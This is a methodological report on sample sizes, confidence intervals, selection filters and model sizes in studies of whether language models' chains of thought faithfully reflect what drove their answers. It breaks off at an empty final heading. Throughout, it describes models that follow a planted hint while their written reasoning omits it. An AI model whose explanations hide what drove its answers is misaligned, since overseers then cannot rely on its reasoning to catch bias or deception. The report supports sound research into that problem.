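# Sample size, statistical power and small test models in studies of language model reasoning faithfulness

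## What faithfulness studies measure

Reasoning faithfulness is the degree to which a language model's written reasoning or explanation reflects what produced its answer. Many models write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that precedes the answer. A model can also write a self-explanation, which is its account of why it gave an answer, before or after the answer itself. Both kinds of text may sound reasonable but leave out the real cause. For example, a model might choose option B because a sentence in the prompt recommended it, then write a derivation of B without mentioning the recommendation.

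Some of the interest in faithfulness comes from AI safety. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that overseers could scan faithful explanations for bias, deception or power-seeking. Faithfulness studies usually report a percentage, which is stronger evidence when it is based on more responses and when the models tested resemble the ones people want to know about.

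### Causal and explanatory faithfulness

Under a common definition, from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg (2020), an explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) use this definition in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, but concede that they have no separate way to learn a model's real reasoning process. *RFEval* (2026), which presents a benchmark for reasoning models, notes that a truly faithful account would have to interpret every internal value in the model, and that researchers have not agreed on a definition. Studies therefore use proxies in the model's behaviour.

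The proxies differ in what they compare. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) defines a faithfulness metric as a function of the question, the answer, the explanation and the model, where the explanation may come before or after the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) quantifies two effects for each concept in a question: the effect that changing the concept has on the answer, and the effect that the model's explanations imply it has. It defines faithfulness as the match between the two.

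Siegel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness means that the text names the factors that drove the answer. Causal faithfulness means that the answer depends on the written reasoning, which is possible only if the reasoning comes first. (Strictly, they define causal faithfulness as requiring both properties, but tests of it generally check only the dependence.) Either property can hold without the other. An explanation written after the answer may identify the right cause even though it cannot have influenced the answer. A model may also follow its written steps closely when those steps never mention the hint that influenced them. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between two causal questions. Editing a chain of thought tests how the model decides given that text, not how it composes an explanation once the answer is fixed.

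### Three tests on one question

Most studies use some version of three tests, and one question from Lanham and colleagues can illustrate all of them. Thirty percent of Huhulians, a fictional people, own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of all Huhulians own at least four? The options are (A) 0.084%, (B) 24%, (C) 4.67%, (D) 7.2% and (E) 15.6%. Their model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose D.

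**The hint test** adds a cue that points to one answer and checks whether a model that switches to that answer mentions the cue. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, first runs each question plain and then runs it again with a hint toward a wrong option. On the TV question the hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model moves from D to B, the response is an influenced case, and it counts as faithful if the chain of thought acknowledges the professor. If the model stays with D, or wanders off to C, or had already picked B without the hint, the response drops out of the score. The faithfulness rate is therefore

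faithful influenced cases ÷ all influenced cases.

Young made 41,832 runs with 12 models, but only 10,276 counted toward the faithfulness rate. Of the rest, 5,976 had no hint, and in 25,394 the model did not switch to the hinted answer. Young also excluded 186 cases where a hint that reordered the options influenced the model, because that hint added no text for a chain of thought to cite. A judge model labelled 7,161 of the 10,276 responses faithful, or 69.7%. Young calls the measure conservative because the scoring can miss indirect acknowledgements of a hint.

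In the **intervention test**, researchers change the model's written reasoning but not the question. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short after each sentence and asked for an answer based on what remained. In a second version, another model inserted a mistake and the original model continued from the mistaken sentence. On the TV question, the inserted sentence gave 20% in place of 24%. The model then computed 6%, which was not among the options, and changed its answer from D to C (4.67%), which indicates that it was using the written reasoning. An unchanged answer suggests post-hoc reasoning, which is produced after the conclusion is settled. Reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

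This count includes unchanged answers as failures. The test does not assess the content of the reasoning, so a chain of thought that omits a hint the model used can still pass if the answer changes when someone edits the text. Lanham and colleagues therefore present each of their tests as ruling out one way of being unfaithful, not as proof of faithfulness.

Results also depend on the scoring rule. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give credit only when the answer changes appropriately. They use arithmetic problems for which a program can recompute the right answer after an edit. The Huhulian response would fail by that standard, because the edited reasoning leads to 6% and the model answered 4.67%.

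**The counterfactual test** changes the question and checks whether the explanation accounts for the model's new answer. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual form, which inserts a word or a few words. In one of its examples, a model judged whether a description of a man in a black suit supports the sentence "A tall person in a suit". Changing the end to "a blue suit" moved the verdict from neutral to contradiction, but the new explanation was only that a man is not a tall person. This explanation counts as unfaithful because it omits "blue", the word that changed the verdict. For the TV question, an experimenter could write "cautious Huhulians" and see whether the answer moves away from D. If it does, a faithful explanation has to contain "cautious".

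When the model's answer does not change, the test provides no relevant information about faithfulness, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states. Yet failure rates are calculated both over all items and over only those whose answer changed, and the two rates can be very different. In one of the setups that Atanasova and colleagues tested, random insertions changed the prediction on 38.85% of the test items. The explanation lacked the inserted word in 60.39% of those changed cases, or 23.46% of all items. The last figure does not show that the other 77% of explanations were faithful, because most of them were for items whose prediction never changed. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) has the same problem with models that read images. Its all-example score counts a failure only when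 the answer changes, so the score can be near its maximum when changes are rare. The study also reports the rate among changed answers.

Passing a word-insertion test is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues noted in 2024 that a model that repeats the whole question as its explanation will always include the inserted word, so it scores perfectly without revealing which words affected its answer. They also objected that the test considers only whether the answer changes. An insertion that raises an option's probability from 49% to 51% can count as influential, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not. They proposed measuring the correlation between how far an insertion shifts the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it. Copying the question earns no credit on this measure because the copy mentions influential and irrelevant words alike.

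### The chance error of a rate

Some results are correlations, but most are proportions: k faithful responses out of n counted ones, so that p = k/n. The proportion in a study will differ somewhat from the one that a much larger study would find. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error that such a draw produces. For a proportion it is

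standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ),

and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below p to 1.96 above it.

Suppose 70 of 100 counted responses are faithful. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 0.046, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of 70% plus or minus 9 percentage points, or 61% to 79%. With 700 faithful responses out of 1,000, the standard error falls to about 0.0145 and the interval narrows to 70% plus or minus 3 points. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so ten times as many responses make it only about three times narrower, and halving it takes four times as many.

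The 95% describes the method. If researchers repeated the study many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. It is not the probability that one particular interval contains it, a common misreading according to Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They also show where the simple formula breaks down. In simulations with 100 items, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If all 20 of 20 responses are faithful, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if 20 responses had settled the matter. One of the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval, whose limits are

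( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

The 95% Wilson confidence interval for 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%. For 70 out of 100, it runs from 60% to 78%, close to the 61% to 79% given by the simpler normal approximation.

The n in these formulas is the number of counted responses. For Young's 69.7%, n is 10,276, which gives an interval of about 0.9 points either way. Using all 41,832 runs as n would make the interval about half as wide. Even 0.9 is probably too small, because the formula assumes independent responses and Young put the same 498 questions to every model.

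An interval of this kind also applies to questions beyond those in the study. The US standards agency NIST, in its report AI 800-3 (2026), distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from performance on the broader universe of similar questions. The choice of questions would add no uncertainty to a claim about Young's 498 questions alone, but nearly every claim about a model's faithfulness covers more than the questions tested.

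### Systematic error

More data reduces random error but not systematic error. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably.

The mistake-insertion test shows how a larger sample can make a faithfulness score more precise without correcting its bias. Lanham and colleagues judged that their procedure produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time. In the worst case, a fifth of the edits contain no real mistake. If none of those edits changes the answer, a model that would respond to 70% of real mistakes scores 0.8 × 70%, or 56%. The interval around that score is about 10 points either way with 100 responses and about 3 with 1,000, but the larger sample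 still estimates 56% rather than the true 70%.

Hint wording can have a similar effect. For DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, Young found a faithfulness rate of 74.8%, while Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to acknowledge. The two studies also scored responses differently, and the model itself may have changed between them. A confidence interval doesn't account for these differences or for mistakes by the classifier, the rule or model that labels each response. Researchers can seldom correct for such biases because they have no independent record of what caused the model's answer.

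### Parameters and small open-weight models

A model's size usually means its parameter count, the number of values that training adjusts. Model names often include this number, as in OLMo-3-7B-Think, which has about 7 billion parameters. A dense model uses all its parameters to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them for each token, so its active parameter count is smaller than its total. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. Which of two models is larger can depend on the count used. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with 117 billion total and 5.1 billion active parameters, has more than three times as many total parameters as the dense OLMo-3.1-32B-Think but about a sixth as many active ones. Young plots faithfulness against active parameters. The active count is the better guide to the computation behind each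 token, while the total determines how much memory a model needs.

Much faithfulness research uses small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and modify. One reason is that small models take less computation to run, and faithfulness tests can require many runs. Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 chains of thought per question and cut each one after every sentence, which required several hundred answers per question. When they compared models of different sizes, they used only the version of the test that needs the least computation, which compares the model's answer with reasoning to its answer without reasoning.

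Access also limits which models a study can test. The correlation test needs the probability of each possible answer, and Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that proprietary models do not always provide it. Other experiments need the model's weights. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), for example, removes concepts from the internal activity of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and measures how much the probability of the answer falls.

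Open-weight developers release models in several sizes, so researchers can vary size within one model family, a group that shares a developer, an architecture and training methods. Siegel and colleagues' 2025 study covers 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. What counts as small depends on the study, and whether findings from small models carry over to much larger ones is disputed. Some open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1, are large, and researchers who use open-weight models may not be running a fixed copy. Young accessed all 12 models through an online service, where a provider can compress or update a model without the researcher's knowledge.

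## Sample sizes and model sizes in published studies

Faithfulness studies often generate thousands of responses but base some of their findings on a few dozen. The table below gives these numbers for six studies from 2025 and 2026, which together cover hint, intervention and counterfactual tests. The previous section introduced three of them: Young's hint test, the 2025 counterfactual test by Siegel and colleagues, and Pan and Pan's intervention test.

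This report has not yet described the other three studies. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a counterfactual test on realistic cases, such as two patient records that differ in one or two details. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) put errors into single reasoning steps and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed.

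The selection favours recent studies that publish their counts, and includes work on model internals and on training, where samples tend to be small. Because the selection is not random, the table cannot be used to estimate how common any practice is across the field. Pan and Pan give the same caution about their review of 18 papers.

Each row is one analysis, since a study may use different samples for different claims. The "smallest subgroup" is the smallest group of responses that a stated finding is based on.

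| Analysis | Questions and responses generated | Counted responses | Smallest subgroup | Samples per question | 95% intervals | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young: hint test | 498 questions, 41,832 runs | 10,276 | About 54 | 1 | None for rates | 12 (7B–685B) |
| Siegel and colleagues: word insertion | 13,035 questions, 60,000 insertions | All for correlations, changed answers for mention rates | About 280 | 1 | Yes | 75 (0.5B–72B) |
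| Mayne and colleagues: predicting answers | 7,000 pairs of questions | 7,000 pairs per model | 1,000 | 1 (many for two models) | Yes | 18 (0.6B–32B, plus proprietary models) |
| Pan and Pan: main run | 1,000 problems, each in original and edited form | 1,000, or 515 with correct answers | 31 | 1 | For gaps between rates | 1 (GLM-5.3) |
| Pan and Pan: smaller runs | 100, 200 and 300 problems | All, or correct answers only | 79 | 1 | For gaps between rates | 3 |
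| Pan and Pan: models with perfect accuracy | 20 and 17 problems | All | 17 | 1 | None | 2 |
| Ye and colleagues: corrupted steps | 100 questions for each of 3 tasks, up to 5 corrupted versions each | Up to 500 versions per task and model | About 31 | 1 | For average scores | 3 (6.7B–9B) |
| Ye and colleagues: path of internal activity | 50 questions per task | 50 per task and model | 50 | 1 | Standard errors only | 3 (6.7B–9B) |
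| Basu and Chakraborty: deleted sentences, large models | Mostly 400–500 questions per task | Answers with several steps | 98 | 1 | None | 16 (up to 1T) |
| Basu and Chakraborty: deleted sentences, small models | 100 questions per model | 100 | 100 | 1 | None | 6 (0.8B–8B) |
| Basu and Chakraborty: artificial tasks | 100 questions for each of 4 tasks | 100 per task and model | 100 | 1 | None | 4 |
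| Basu and Chakraborty: attention | 50 questions for each of 5 tasks | 50 per task and model | 50 | 1 | None | 3 (two are 0.6B and 8B) |
| Basu and Chakraborty: layers | 15 questions | 15 | 15 | 1 | None | 1 (1.5B) |
| Basu and Chakraborty: training | 200 questions, 5 training methods | 200 | 200 | 1 pass | None | 1 (1.5B) |

### From 41,832 runs to about 54 responses

Young's overall faithfulness rate is based on 10,276 influenced cases across 12 models and five text hints, or 60 model-hint combinations. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), gives the counts for each model. The margins of error below use the simple formula for a proportion.

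| Group of influenced cases | Counted responses | Faithfulness rate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models and text hints | 10,276 | 69.7% | ±0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the most cases | 1,308 | 68.3% | ±2.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, the model with the fewest | 554 | 73.1% | ±3.7 |
| All models, consistency hint | 650 | 35.5% | ±3.7 |
| One model, consistency hint | About 54 | 35.5% | ±13 |

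The consistency hint tells the model that it chose a particular answer in an earlier conversation. It produced the lowest faithfulness rate of the five hints, which Young presents as a main finding. It also left the fewest cases for measuring faithfulness, because models moved to the hinted answer in only 650 of 5,976 runs, or 11%. A hint that claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key moved models to the hinted answer in 54% of its runs, which left 3,232 cases. A hint that models usually ignore therefore needs many more runs for an equally precise rate.

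The figure of 54 is an average, 650 cases divided by 12 models. The actual number varies by model, and Young gives percentages for each combination of model and hint but not the counts. For the consistency hint, the rate is 13.9% for Step-3.5-Flash and 16.7% for GPT-OSS-120B, both of which Young singles out as very low.

The reported percentages partly limit what the missing counts could be. A rate that rounds to 13.9% requires a group of at least 36, and 5 faithful responses out of 36 would have a 95% Wilson interval of 6% to 29%. Without the count, a reader can't tell whether the 16.7% is, for example, 9 out of 54, which would have an interval of 9% to 29%, or 1 out of 6, which would have an interval of 3% to 56%.

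The overall margin is probably too narrow, because each question supplies about 21 influenced cases on average. Within one model and one hint, a question appears at most once, so the simple formula is more reasonable there. Young acknowledges that 498 questions may be too few for rarely effective hints or for comparisons between academic subjects. The 300 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, cover 57 subjects, or about five questions per subject.

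### Designs that count most responses

The counterfactual test by Mayne and colleagues does not require the model's answer to change. A model first answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees this answer along with another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. The predictor guesses what the first model will say about the second record, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

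(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 85%, the score is 25%, because they remove a quarter of the errors. A pair of records is included whether or not the first model's answer changes, so each of the 18 models has 7,000 pairs, with 1,000 from each of seven datasets.

Mayne and colleagues report narrow intervals for how often an explanation led all five of their predictors to the wrong guess. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 7.7%, with a 95% interval of 7.0% to 8.5%. The five predictors made two guesses per pair for each of 18 models, a total of 1.26 million, but these guesses cover only 7,000 pairs. Adding predictors reduces the influence of any one predictor, but it does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

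When the predictor is already right without the explanation, the explanation cannot improve its guess, so the 7,000 pairs are not all equally informative. If the predictor starts at 80% accuracy, only 1,400 pairs leave room for improvement. Mayne and colleagues note that their score becomes noisier as this number falls. The larger sample makes the score more precise, but the score measures how useful explanations are for prediction, so it is not a substitute for a hint test, which looks for one known omission.

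Siegel and colleagues started with an even larger sample, but their word-insertion test depends on insertions that change the model's answer, which are rare. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions, kept the 5% of results that a model judged most natural, and tested 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets. In one dataset, ComVE, the task is to identify which of two sentences violates common sense. Only about 280 of the ComVE insertions, or 1.4%, changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer.

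Only those 280 cases can be used to estimate how often explanations mention influential words. If the rate is near 50%, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way. A correlation uses all 20,000 insertions, but the other 19,720 only show how often explanations mention words that made no difference to the answer.

The 20,000 insertions also come from only 999 ComVE questions, or about 20 per question. Siegel and colleagues account for this by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the original one and measuring how much the result varies. They draw whole questions, so that insertions into the same question stay together.

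Pan and Pan can score every response because a program checks the answers. Their main run has 1,000 problems, and a missing or unreadable answer counts as a failure. Restricting the sample to problems that the model first answered correctly leaves 515 and can also bias the faithfulness rate. They then divide these problems by the number of operations that an experimenter could edit. In the group with 11 operations, the model answered 31 of 103 problems correctly. The faithfulness rate among those 31 is 61.3%, with a margin of error of about 17 points.

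### Tests of single reasoning steps

Studies of single steps can obtain many measurements from a few questions. Ye and colleagues used 100 questions for each of three tasks: matching brackets, drawing conclusions about invented categories, and solving school mathematics problems. They changed one step, for example from "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and removed everything after it. They measured how far the model's raw score for the right answer exceeded its highest score for a wrong one. Their metric is the percentage of this lead that disappears after the change. A negative value means that the error increased the lead.

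Average values come with bootstrapped 95% intervals, and some are wide. On the mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B lost 96.7% of its lead, with an interval of 69.4% to 122.3%. (A loss above 100% means that a wrong answer moved ahead.)

Ye and colleagues' central claim is that there is a "reasoning horizon", the step at which an error does the most damage, 70–85% of the way through the reasoning. To find it, they average the results separately for each step position. The task with invented categories has 16 steps. With 100 questions and up to five corrupted versions of each, there are at most about 31 versions per position on average.

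The table of horizons gives no uncertainty intervals, although chance can change which of several noisy averages is highest. On the 16-step task, the horizon for two of the three models is the last step, which is outside the 70–85% range. Ye and colleagues report that a second method of locating the horizon agrees to within one step. That check uses the same averages, so it cannot show whether a new set of questions would give the same location.

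The number of counted responses is also unclear for one result. Ye and colleagues say they include only questions the model answered correctly, yet for Gemma-2-9B on bracket matching they report both 0% accuracy and a score of 12.4%, with an interval of 9.8% to 14.6%. For Llama on the same task, the main results give a score of 3.0%, which lies outside the interval in the appendix (0.6%, with an interval of −0.2% to 2.1%).

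Basu and Chakraborty use more questions and a simpler outcome. They delete each sentence of a model's reasoning in turn and record the share of deletions that change the answer. A film review reading "very, very slow" gave five deletions for GPT-5.4 and nine for MiniMax-M2.5, one for each step the model wrote. Deletions from the same reasoning are related, so the number of questions is a safer guide to precision than the number of deletions.

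Most results for large models are based on 400 to 500 questions. The smallest group is 98 questions, for Qwen3.5-397B on sentiment classification, although the results table's caption gives a range of 133 to 500. Deletions changed that model's answer 8.2% of the time. If each question counts as one observation, the margin of error is up to about 5 percentage points.

The results tables contain no uncertainty intervals, which makes differences of a few points between models harder to judge. On sentiment, deletions changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time and o4-mini's 88.3% of the time, a gap so large that the missing intervals matter little.

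Some models also write too little for this test. Basu and Chakraborty found that GPT-OSS-120B wrote several steps for 99% of sentiment questions but only 38% of medical ones. Many of its medical answers were a single letter, so there was no sentence to delete.

### Model internals and training

The smallest samples in the table come from analyses of internal activity. Ye and colleagues used 50 questions per task to measure how directly a model's internal state moves from its starting point to its final one. Basu and Chakraborty also used 50 per task when they compared a model's attention to its real reasoning with its attention to the same sentences in random order. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text.)

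The study labelled a difference of 7 points or more "semantic", meaning that the model processed the content of the reasoning, and generally labelled smaller differences "positional". A DeepSeek-R1 model had a 7-point difference on mathematics and was labelled "semantic", while Qwen3-0.6B had a 6-point difference on science questions and was labelled "borderline". With 50 questions and no confidence intervals, a one-point gap is weak grounds for giving the two models different labels.

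In a further analysis, Basu and Chakraborty used 15 mathematics questions and one model with 1.5 billion parameters. They examined which word the model would predict at each of its 28 layers, the successive stages of its computation. The top prediction settled at layer 7, which they interpret as an early commitment to an answer. Even if all 15 questions had shown this pattern, the 95% Wilson interval for its frequency would run from 80% to 100%, and would apply only to similar questions put to that model.

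Basu and Chakraborty's training experiment used the same 1.5B model and 200 questions. It compared five training methods, including two that reward the model when deleting a step changes its answer. Those two ended with average rewards of −0.14 and −0.13, compared with −0.33 to −0.34 for the others. The results do not show how much the rewards would vary if training were repeated with different random seeds. Adding questions would not show this either, because it requires more training runs. Basu and Chakraborty call the experiment an initial proof of concept and say that it needs confirmation on models of at least 7B.

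Cost helps explain these small samples. Basu and Chakraborty say their deletion test costs $1–2 per model and task, while analyzing the internals of one 70B model on one task takes hundreds of GPU-hours.

Martin Tutek and colleagues (2025) alter a model's weights so that it unlearns a single reasoning step. According to Pan and Pan's review, Tutek's team compares only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, which reduces the sample size.

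Paul Bogdan and colleagues (2025) estimate how much individual sentences matter by generating reasoning repeatedly, 100 times according to Basu and Chakraborty. Many runs give a precise estimate for one sentence in one piece of reasoning, but they cannot show whether similar sentences matter as much in other questions. Pan and Pan report that the mathematics part of the study balances correct and incorrect reasoning, while the MMLU part uses only correct reasoning.

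### Repeated samples and intervals

All six studies use one response per question and condition in their main analyses. Most set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero so that the model always picks its most probable next token. The output may still vary between runs. Pan and Pan sometimes received different responses to the same request at temperature zero and kept the first complete one. In a hint test, an answer that varies can match the hinted option by chance and be counted as influenced by the hint.

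Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of such variation for two models by sampling many answers to each question. They calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always gives a model's most common answer. It would score 100% on a perfectly consistent model, but it scored 77.8% on Qwen3-32B and 91.0% on Gemma-3-27B. The actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%. Inconsistent answers account for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and about a seventh of Gemma's. With only one sample per question, a study could mistake all of that shortfall for unfaithfulness.

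Four of the six studies report 95% intervals for at least some main results. Mayne et al. and Siegel et al. do so most consistently. Ye et al. give them for average scores. Pan and Pan give them for the difference between the rate among correct answers and the rate among all answers, but not for either rate alone. That difference was 7.4 points (4.3 to 10.4) in the run of 1,000 problems and 1.6 points (−3.4 to 6.6) in the run of 100.

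Young gives no intervals for the rates reported, and neither do Basu and Chakraborty. Young's companion paper describes a method for putting an interval around the correlation between two rankings of models, but gives none for its faithfulness rates. The two papers publish counts for each model and each hint, so readers can calculate approximate intervals for those, but not for one model under one hint, where the uncertainty is greatest. The reasoning horizon analysis, the 15-question study of layers and the comparison of training methods also lack intervals, and each relies on a small sample or a single small model.

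### Numbers and sizes of models

The main analyses cover between 3 and 75 models. Earlier hint tests often covered fewer. Young describes one by Yanda Chen and colleagues that tested two models, and another by Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers that tested only DeepSeek-R1, on 445 logic puzzles.

The number of models in a study can overstate their variety. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models, including 34 pretrained models and versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families. Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 large models by deleting sentences, but one of their claims about safety is based on a correlation across the 11 models for which they had complete data.

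Model size varies with the method. Tests that need only a model's written output include proprietary models and very large ones, such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (685B parameters) and Kimi-K2.5 (1T). The analyses of internal activity in the table mostly use models between 0.6B and 9B, and the only training experiment uses a 1.5B model.

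## Which responses enter the score

Most faithfulness rates exclude some responses. A researcher may keep only the questions a model answered correctly, or only the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Filtering shrinks the sample, which widens the confidence interval, and it also limits which questions the rate describes. A rate calculated from correct answers applies only to questions the model can answer, even if the sample of correct answers is made larger.

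### Three common filters

The question about Huhulian televisions, whose correct answer is D, illustrates the three usual filters. A correctness filter keeps the response if the model chose D. An influence filter, which every hint test uses, keeps it if the model chose another option without the hint and the hinted option with it. An agreement filter keeps it if the model chose the same option with and without a chain of thought, even if that option is wrong.

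These filters can leave very different sets of responses. When hints point to wrong options, as in Young's study, influenced responses are wrong unless the answer key has an error. A faithfulness rate for influenced responses and one for correct responses may therefore be calculated from entirely different responses, even for the same model and questions.

An agreement filter removes responses in which reasoning changed the model's answer. For example, it drops a response if the model guesses B when it has to answer immediately but chooses D after reasoning. In the tests by Lanham and colleagues, such a filter would have kept over 90% of the science questions but under 40% of the algebra problems.

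Some studies combine filters. *CRoS* (2026), which presents a training method for faithfulness, counts a response only if the model was right without the hint and switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested. Its stated reason is that a change from a correct answer is easier to attribute to the hint than to the model's own errors.

Pan and Pan reviewed the criteria 18 papers use to select responses for scoring. They note that Iván Arcuschin and colleagues use only correct answers in their analysis of Putnam competition problems. The MMLU part of Bogdan's study does the same. Tutek's team uses an agreement filter, and Yanda Chen's team uses influenced cases. Several others, including Lanham and colleagues, score all the reasoning they collect.

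The review also separates these choices from filters that do not affect a reported rate, such as some papers' selection of correct answers for training data or prompt examples. Other papers use different rules for different results, so readers have to check the rule for each result. Arcuschin's team, for example, restricts the Putnam analysis to correct answers but keeps all the question pairs in another analysis.

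### The gap between correct answers and all answers

Pan and Pan derive exactly how far a correctness filter moves a faithfulness rate. Let A equal 1 when the model responds appropriately to an edit and 0 when it does not. Let C equal 1 when its answer to the original problem is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Writing E for an average over all problems, the full rate is E[A]. The correct-only rate is the share of correct answers that also have an appropriate response, E[AC] ÷ E[C]. The gap between them is

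E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = ( E[AC] − E[A]E[C] ) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

The numerator is the covariance of A and C, which is positive when appropriate responses and correct answers occur together more often than they would if unrelated. The denominator is the model's accuracy. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds whatever the reason for the association.

Pan and Pan's main run put 1,000 arithmetic problems to GLM-5.3, with these results:

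| | Appropriate response to the edit | No appropriate response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| Total | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

The rate across all responses is 507 out of 1,000, or 50.7%. Among correct answers it is 299 out of 515, or 58.1%. The covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515, or about 0.038, and dividing it by 0.515 gives the gap of 7.4 percentage points between the two rates.

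The same gap can be written in a way that is easier to interpret:

gap = share of wrong answers × (rate among correct answers − rate among wrong answers).

For GLM-5.3 this is 0.485 × (58.1 − 42.9), which is again 7.4 points. A filter therefore changes the score most when a model is often wrong and its faithfulness differs between right and wrong answers. At 100% accuracy the gap is zero because the filter removes nothing.

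Pan and Pan ran the same comparison on three other models that made mistakes:

| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Rate, all answers | Rate, correct answers | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
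| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

All four gaps are positive, but two of their intervals include zero. When Pan and Pan pooled the runs, the odds of an appropriate response were 1.7 times as high for correct answers as for wrong ones. The pooled association weakened without GLM-5.3 but remained statistically significant (p = 0.025). Dropping missing or unreadable responses, instead of counting them as failures, reduced every gap by less than one point.

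### Harder problems and the remaining gap

One explanation is that a correctness filter selects easier problems. Pan and Pan split the GLM-5.3 results by the number of operations that an experimenter could edit:

| Editable operations | Problems | Accuracy | Rate, all answers | Rate, correct answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 75% | 92.2% | 94.2% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 104 | 66% | 75.0% | 73.9% | −1.1 |
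| 3 | 232 | 56% | 37.9% | 40.8% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 223 | 51% | 42.6% | 49.6% | 7.0 |
| 7 | 100 | 42% | 32.0% | 40.5% | 8.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 36% | 41.5% | 50.0% | 8.5 |
| 11 | 103 | 30% | 55.3% | 61.3% | 6.0 |

Problems with one operation make up 11.5% of the full sample but 16.7% of the correct answers. Since they have the highest rate of appropriate responses, their larger share raises the correct-only rate. This kind of shift between groups accounts for 3.1 points (42.8%) of the 7.4-point gap. The other 4.2 points come from differences between right and wrong answers to problems with the same number of operations.

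The 42.8% is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 27% to 69%, and it depends on how difficulty is measured. Pan and Pan attribute only 26.6% of the gap to differences between groups when they measure difficulty by how much an edit changes the correct answer. The number of operations is also an imperfect measure, because accuracy falls steadily as it rises, but the rate of appropriate responses falls and then recovers. Pan and Pan suggest that the problems with 11 operations may be easier in one respect, because their steps tend to form a single sequence instead of branching.

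Another possible cause is the way Pan and Pan score an edit. They give the model a new copy of the problem with one intermediate value supplied, rather than having it continue from its own altered reasoning, and they give credit for the right answer to that version. A and C therefore both measure success on closely related arithmetic problems, and skill at arithmetic would raise both. The formula for the gap still holds, but a test that edits a model's own chain of thought could produce a gap of a different size.

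Only the arithmetic problems provide useful evidence about the size of the gap. Pan and Pan also tried logic circuits, but GLM-5.3 answered 99.5% of them correctly, so the filter had almost nothing to remove. In a trial with 20 problems about paths through a network, only three responses to the edited versions were readable. Most questions in ordinary language have no unique correct answer after an edit, so the same method is hard to apply to them.

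### A check with human labels

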